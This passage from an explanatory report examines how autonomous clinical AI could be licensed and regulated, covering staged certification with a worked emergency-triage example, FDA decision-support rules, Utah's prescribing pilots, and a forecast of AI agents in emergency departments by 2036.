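Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel extend licensing to what they call autonomous clinical AI. Hodges (2026) describes this in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* as agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel base their argument partly on the shortage of clinicians. The shortage seems a good reason to test autonomous systems where people would otherwise wait months or see nobody, since an imperfect AI might still be better than no care. It is a weaker reason to use these systems where a nurse is already available.

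### Exams, updates and liability

Exams work fairly well for doctors partly because related abilities tend to go together in people, which may not be true of models. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, calls this the models' "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can excel at one test and fail badly at another. McCoy made the point in a Medscape article, reposted by Awesome Capital as *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), and wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board exams. ChatGPT Health showed this problem on asthma when it recognised a warning sign in the blood results but still advised waiting. This is a strong objection to certifying a model by exam alone, but a much weaker one to the proposals above, which all include supervised practice.

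Updates are harder to deal with because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes gradually. The company selling the product may not control the timing. Annual retesting could leave a new model untested for up to a year. A better rule would tie the licence to one version of the model and require the developer to repeat the tests before switching. A fixed set of test cases could still miss a new kind of failure, so an important update should also run for a time on real patients' cases without staff seeing its advice.

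Under the licensing scheme, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for errors while the AI's licence is restricted or its function is high-risk, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. It is sensible for liability to follow control. But Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call responsibility for errors a "thorny question" and doubt whether medical boards' approach can be extended to AI with the necessary expertise.

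If promotion transfers liability to the developer, the scheme could also give companies a reason to keep a product officially supervised while advertising how little supervision it needs. Clinicians would then carry the risk for decisions they had little time to check. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that it isn't realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output.

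### A second opinion at triage

For example, the stages could apply to software that reads the triage notes of adults arriving at one emergency department and flags anyone who may need a doctor sooner than the nurse's rating implies. The software isn't allowed to lower a rating, but it can still lengthen Ruth's wait by moving other people ahead of her.

Suppose the department sees 6,000 adults a month. Independent doctors later review the records and decide that 300 of the adults needed urgent care, and that the nurses under-triaged 60 of them (20%). The thresholds below are only examples.

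| Stage | What the software does | What it must show to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | Answers nurses' general questions without seeing records | No dangerous answers to 300 varied questions |
| Silent trial | Reads every note, but staff don't see its flags | Flags more than half of under-triaged patients, and at most 5% of all patients |
| Supervised practice | Shows its flags to the nurse, who decides | Reduces under-triage in a randomised trial without dangerous delays for others; nurses' corrections prevent few errors |
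| Limited autonomy | Moves flagged patients up the queue, though a nurse can reverse it | Any wider task starts again with a silent trial |

Suppose that in the first month of the silent trial the software flags 300 patients, including 36 (60%) of the 60 whom the nurses underrated. With so few underrated patients, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 47% to 71%. If the software keeps up the same rate for three months, the interval narrows to 53–67%, and the department can be fairly confident that it catches more than half of underrated patients.

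Only about one flag in eight is correct, though. If each flag takes three minutes to check, staff will spend 15 hours a month checking them, or 25 minutes for each under-triaged patient they find. That is probably a good use of time if the patients are like Ruth, but it may not be if most would have seen a doctor ten minutes later anyway.

Once nurses can see the flags, they might act on 80% of the correct ones. Under-triage would then fall from 60 patients a month to about 31, if the nurses stay as careful as before. They may not, because a nurse who is unsure about Ruth could be reassured when no flag appears. The randomised trial therefore has to count mistakes among all the urgent patients, including those the software never flagged.

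The hospital should also set a stopping rule in advance. It might switch the software off if independent reviewers link a death or serious injury to it, or if nurses using it under-triage 75 or more of the 300 urgent patients in a month. If the software had no effect and under-triage stayed at 20%, chance alone would push the count to 75 in about 2% of months, which means a false alarm in roughly one year in five. If the software raised under-triage to 30%, the count would reach 75 in about 97% of months. After a stop, the software would return to the silent trial until someone had found the cause.

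Checking for harm to smaller groups would take longer. If 30 of the urgent patients spoke little English, a month's results would be too noisy to show whether the software harmed that group. The hospital would have to pool results from several months or several hospitals before granting the software any autonomy.

### Where the FDA draws the line

American law requires evidence of this kind, if at all, only when software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Officials went through its four conditions at a public meeting in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). To fall outside the definition of a device, software must:

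- avoid analysing medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing (ordinary vital signs, taken once, are generally acceptable)
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines
- give recommendations to a health professional without directing or replacing their judgement
- let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

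The FDA treats software that gives a specific diagnosis as failing the third condition. But it doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software that gives a professional a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which is very close to what o1 did at Beth Israel.

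The FDA treats software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts staff as a medical device. It reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, because they don't have time to consider other information. Use in an emergency setting doesn't by itself determine whether software is a device. A list of possible diagnoses for Ruth's doctor to consider might therefore escape regulation, while an alert to the nurse that Ruth may have a dangerous clot probably wouldn't, even if the same model produced both.

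Stricter rules make sense when staff have less time to think. The fourth condition is weak because it covers whether clinicians can check the advice, not whether they do. Penda's clinicians, for example, kept more than half of AI Consult's harmful recommendations. The four conditions also set no minimum accuracy. According to the Medscape article that Awesome Capital reposted, developers classify nearly all AI platforms as decision support. If that is true, much of the market is outside the FDA's review.

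Being regulated as a device doesn't guarantee strong evidence either. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is much like one already on sale (epocrates). *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised had links to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had tested just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. More than 1,000 of the devices are for radiology, and some of those may not need such a trial because they do modest jobs such as measuring, but a system that decides who waits for a doctor would need one.

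### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on assessing generative AI by its competence, an idea it took partly from how physicians are trained and evaluated. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not change policy. The comment period closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

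The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice about whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks as high risk even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower that risk.

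Developers would first run laboratory-style tests of the finished product, covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across patient groups and, for agents, the ability to plan and use tools safely. The tests would penalise sending everyone to hospital as well as missing emergencies. Developers would then confirm the results by one or more of five methods: testing on old patient records, running the software without showing clinicians its output, using actors as patients, having clinicians review real cases, or conducting a prospective study. The FDA wouldn't always require a prospective study, but it should for triage, because the other four methods can't show whether nurses become less careful once they have the software.

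The FDA hasn't decided whom to compare AI with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options: a panel of qualified clinicians who reach a consensus, or "a median clinician in practice". A panel would usually be harder to match because its members can correct one another. For a second opinion at triage, it is more useful to compare AI with the department's own nurses working as usual, because that is the care patients would get without the software.

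The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, strongly favours this. It correctly argues that a study before launch captures only one version of a model and one group of patients. But monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. The trade seems reasonable where mistakes are mild and quickly noticed, but poor in triage, where the first sign of trouble could be a death. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA has previously been reluctant to make this trade and might need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

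The FDA is already experimenting with something similar. It is letting four companies deploy digital health products without standard authorisation in exchange for performance data, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026).

### Autonomous care in practice

The FDA doesn't seem to have approved a trial of an AI that treats patients without a clinician reviewing each decision. It has cleared UpDoc, software that lets an LLM talk to patients, but only for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes it as a bounded tool, not an autonomous AI doctor. The federal health research agency ARPA-H is funding an agent that would adjust heart patients' medication around the clock. No FDA-authorised agent of that kind existed in June, according to Tech Times' *ARPA-H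 Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026).

Utah has gone further. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with the relevant regulator to adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that reviewers sample about 10%.

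In October a second company, Nolla Health, got permission for its AI to diagnose mild-to-moderate acne from a face scan and prescribe one of eight topical treatments. Doctors will approve the first 100 prescriptions in advance and review the next 400 weekly, then at least 10% of the total each month, as TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports.

The Doctronic pilot has met more resistance. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that renewing a prescription often takes judgement, because the patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue or a new drug may interact with the old one. Acne creams look like a better place to start,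 because their side effects are limited to irritation or dryness, according to Nolla's chief executive.

Both pilots resemble staged certification, but their early checks cover few cases. If doctors found no harmful errors in Doctronic's first 250 renewals of a drug class, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. For Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the figure is about 3%.

The later checks are weaker still, because reviewers look at only a random 10% of prescriptions. The software would have to issue about 22 harmful prescriptions before reviewers had a 90% chance of seeing even one. Utah could find problems sooner by reviewing every renewal for patients with overdue tests or newly added drugs, and by contacting patients afterwards to ask how they are.

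## Will AI agents be common in emergency departments within ten years?

AI agents will probably be common in emergency departments by 2036, if "agent" means software that reads a patient's record unprompted and suggests what to do next. It is much less certain that AI will routinely order tests there without a clinician approving each one. Current adoption figures are little help in predicting either, because most of the AI that emergency doctors report using drafts notes, answers questions or helps interpret scans.

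### Where the forecast came from

On 1 May 2026, the day after the Perspective and the study appeared, Semafor reported in *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) that AI agents would likely be common in emergency medicine in ten years, leading to faster and more informed decisions. Semafor attributed this to Science, which could mean the study, the Perspective or a story by Science's news staff, since Science published all three.

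The forecast matches the opening of Perri Thaler's news story. Smithsonian magazine quotes Thaler's interviews with the researchers. Neither Flinders University's statement nor the trade coverage of the Perspective contains the forecast, so there is no good reason to credit it to Cornelisse and Hopkins.

It is therefore best read as a journalist's expectation, not a research finding. Brodeur and colleagues didn't study how quickly hospitals adopt AI, and o1 wasn't acting as an agent when it listed diagnoses for the Beth Israel patients.

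### What counts as an agent

People use the word "agent" loosely. Harvard Magazine called o1-preview an "advanced AI agent", though it only answered the questions that researchers gave it. Oracle sells hospitals a "Clinical AI Agent" for nurses that searches records by voice, writes summaries and helps with bedside charting (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*). If every product called an agent counted, the forecast could come true without any software doing what most readers would expect an agent to do.

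Rose and Preiksaitis, emergency physicians at Stanford, make a similar complaint about adoption surveys in *What Do We Mean When We Say “AI?”* (2025). Some emergency clinicians take "AI" to mean a chatbot, while others include simple risk calculators. Rose and Preiksaitis want to know which tool a doctor used, for which task, with what data and oversight, and how much was at stake.

Separating four jobs makes the forecast easier to test:

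| Job | What the AI might do for Ruth | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes notes | Drafts the record while the doctor questions her | No |
| Answers when asked | Lists causes of breathlessness after the doctor types in her symptoms | Usually not |
| Watches the record | Notices the long flight and warns the nurse about a clot | Only if it takes further steps, such as proposing a scan and reassessing her after the result |
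| Orders tests | Requests the scan and acts on the result | Yes |

### Notes and answers

The most direct figures come from *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 658 members of the American College of Emergency Physicians. About 18% regularly used AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, 22% used AI decision support, and about 31% used tools their hospital hadn't supplied, such as ChatGPT. The respondents were only 2% of the college's members, and doctors interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true figures could be much lower.

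In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026. Doctors had a note-taking tool available and used it in 18.2% of the visits. An earlier analysis of the first eight months found 11.2%, so if the two analyses counted similar visits, doctors must have used the tool in close to 30% of visits in the last five months.

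The tool saved about 73 seconds of writing per visit during the shift. Over 20 patients, that would be 24 minutes if doctors used it for every visit, but at the average rate of use it is about four. Doctors chose to use it for 40% of telemedicine visits and 10% of visits in the main treatment area, and the study excluded the resuscitation area. Agents may also be adopted first for the patients who are least ill.

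Surveys of whole health systems find much higher adoption. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* puts adoption of AI note-taking at 68%. All 43 systems in a Duke-led survey had at least begun work on AI note-taking, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Stanford would count as an adopter in such a survey, even though its emergency doctors wrote most of their notes without the tool.

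The best trend data on AI that answers when asked cover doctors in every specialty. The American Medical Association, the biggest US physicians' group, surveyed 1,692 doctors in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% used it to summarise medical research, up from 13%.

Projections from two surveys can give only a rough sense of scale. Use for diagnosis would reach about 42% in 2036 if it kept rising by 2.5 percentage points a year, or about 61% if the odds of using it kept growing by half every two years. Doctors could adopt it faster than either projection, as they did with research summaries. More than half of US physicians now use AI daily, according to a Doximity survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). Doximity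 makes AI tools for doctors, so it has an interest in the result.

### Alerts and orders

For years, hospitals have used software that monitors patient records, though most of it isn't an agent. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, quotes a federal figure that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most of these tools are risk scores, which calculate a patient's chance of some event and may trigger a warning. The federal figure covers whole hospitals, not emergency departments specifically. In the emergency physicians' survey, only 15% reported AI for triage, managing capacity or staffing.

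A tool that might have helped Ruth already exists. Kerstin de Wit, an emergency medicine professor at Queen's University in Canada, developed PE Nudge, which uses symptoms, vital signs and medical history to flag patients who may have a clot in the lung. De Wit's team has validated it on old charts. *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, the team hadn't found a hospital willing to commit the technical staff to connect it to live records.

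An agent would need deeper access to the record system than PE Nudge, which is a single alert. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) reports that current medical agents mostly do preparatory work, such as gathering information, and leave final decisions to people. Many require a clinician's explicit approval before any high-impact action. MIRA ordered its own tests, but only in a simulated hospital.

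McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, cite a figure that 3% of health systems have deployed agentic AI. This is the nearest thing to an overall adoption figure, but they are consultants repeating someone else's number, and it isn't specific to emergency departments or to clinical work. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (Dash, Macalalad and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the emergency physicians' college, looks more broadly at AI tools for the specialty and reports that most remain in research, pilots or validation, though deployment is accelerating.

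### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Doctors' own habits are probably the strongest reason to expect AI agents to become common. An emergency doctor can open a chatbot on a phone without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. Hashim Kareemi, an emergency physician in Vancouver, told Glauser about consulting OpenEvidence, a search tool that cites medical research, for a patient who had developed skin swelling while taking a drug. The tool suggested alternative drugs and doses and estimated the risk that the swelling would return. Doctors who get useful answers this way may soon want a version that can read the patient's record for them.

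Rapid progress in AI also makes widespread use more likely. Thomas Buckley told Science that o1, first released in late 2024, was "kind of like ancient history" by the time the study came out. Ten more years of progress could easily remove many of the errors that worry hospitals now. Better models won't help PE Nudge much, though, because it is held up by a lack of engineers rather than by poor accuracy.

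Crowding makes AI agents more attractive to emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports that Americans make about 155 million emergency visits a year and that the visit rate has risen by 31.5% in two decades. Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* that close to 60% of emergency physicians are burned out. De Wit thinks clots are especially easy to overlook in packed departments, where doctors often see patients in hallways. But a department under that much pressure also has little time to test new software or train staff to use it, so crowding probably raises demand for agents more than supply.

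### Reasons to expect slower adoption

Connecting software to a hospital's records is slow. De Wit expects it would take many months of research just to make sure PE Nudge picks out the right information. Alun Ackery, an emergency physician in Toronto who helped create a tool for brain injuries, told Glauser that researchers often need a separate data-sharing agreement with each hospital, even after an ethics board has approved the study. Dash and colleagues estimate that developing or piloting a product with a hospital can take from many months to years.

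Some departments also have no one to lead the work. In *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, a survey of 65 UK and Irish emergency departments that treat children, 26 had no digital lead.

Ten years is long enough to get through delays like these, at least in large hospitals. Many hospitals use the same few record systems, and if the companies that make them build in agents, a hospital might only have to switch one on. Small hospitals with older systems and few technical staff would still lag.

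Workload may be harder to overcome. Alister Martin, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared closing the existing pop-ups in a patient's record to "a sword fight". Martin would rather have a summary of the patient's chart, because an emergency doctor has about three minutes to review it when a patient arrives by ambulance. Even appropriate advice can go unread. In SHAKED, clinicians' use of it fell by more than half in four weeks. An agent that did the preparatory work without interrupting anyone would have a better chance of being adopted than one that added more warnings.

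Unsettled liability gives hospitals another reason to wait. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors when AI products harm patients despite proper use.

The lack of trials showing that AI improves patients' health is the best argument for going slowly, but it may not slow adoption much. Hospitals adopted predictive AI widely even though few products had such evidence. Glauser describes one result, a sepsis algorithm that had learned to treat a prescription for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors prescribe antibiotics after they suspect sepsis, so the warning sometimes came after they had acted. Sossong and colleagues found that the evidence on note-taking AI in emergency departments is also limited and largely observational, but hospitals are buying these tools anyway.

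### Is it malpractice not to ask?

Semafor also quoted the unnamed chief executive of a medical AI start-up, who wanted a shorter timeline than ten years. The executive thought it bordered on "malpractice" for doctors not to already be using the most advanced models for second opinions.

This was probably Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn. Moneywise's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman says doctors who don't use AI* quotes him saying almost the same thing about difficult cases, though it describes him as a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Manas AI, not its chief executive. Hoffman also helped fund OpenAI in its early days. Anyone running a medical AI company stands to gain if doctors come to feel they must use AI, and an early backer of OpenAI may gain too.

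The commercial interest doesn't make the claim wrong, but it is too early to call a doctor negligent for working without AI. The trials so far show a small average gain in diagnostic accuracy and no clear gain in patients' health. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* points out that medicine normally adopts a technology only after proof that it improves care, and treats it as standard practice only later. A second opinion still costs little, and a good model may well suggest something useful on a case that has baffled a doctor.

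In October 2026, the AMA and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Their members also have an interest in the outcome. If most doctors start consulting AI, though, a court might eventually ask why one of them hadn't, and fear of that question could speed up adoption whatever the evidence shows.

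### What would settle it by 2036

The forecast gives no threshold for "commonplace", so anyone testing it has to choose one. A fair test would count only software that reads the record unprompted and takes at least two linked steps, such as proposing a scan for Ruth and then revising its advice when the result arrives. Software would still count if a clinician approved each step.

The forecast would be right if a representative survey in spring 2036 found that more than half of US emergency departments routinely used such agents, and did so for at least a quarter of their visits. That would be more than 19 million visits a year at today's volume, assuming departments of average size. The visit threshold is needed because a department can own a tool that its doctors rarely use. The forecast would be wrong if fewer than one in ten departments used agents this way, even if every department had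 AI that drafted notes and answered questions. A result between these thresholds would mean that agents had spread but weren't yet common.

Since a single hospital can take years to adopt a product, agents would probably need to be in routine use in at least a tenth of emergency departments by about 2031 to become common within ten years. If they were still mostly in pilots by then, the forecast would be unlikely to come true.

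A stronger version of the forecast, in which AI orders tests without prior approval, needs to be measured separately. Hospitals could count these orders using their record systems, which already log staff activity in enough detail for the Stanford researchers to measure writing time in seconds. If AI placed even 5% of emergency test orders this way in 2036, that would be a bigger change than universal AI note-taking.

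Semafor's version of the prediction also included faster and more informed decisions, which adoption alone wouldn't confirm. Researchers would have to compare departments with and without agents, ideally by assigning the agents at random. They would have to measure how long patients with dangerous conditions waited for the right treatment and how often doctors sent them home by mistake.
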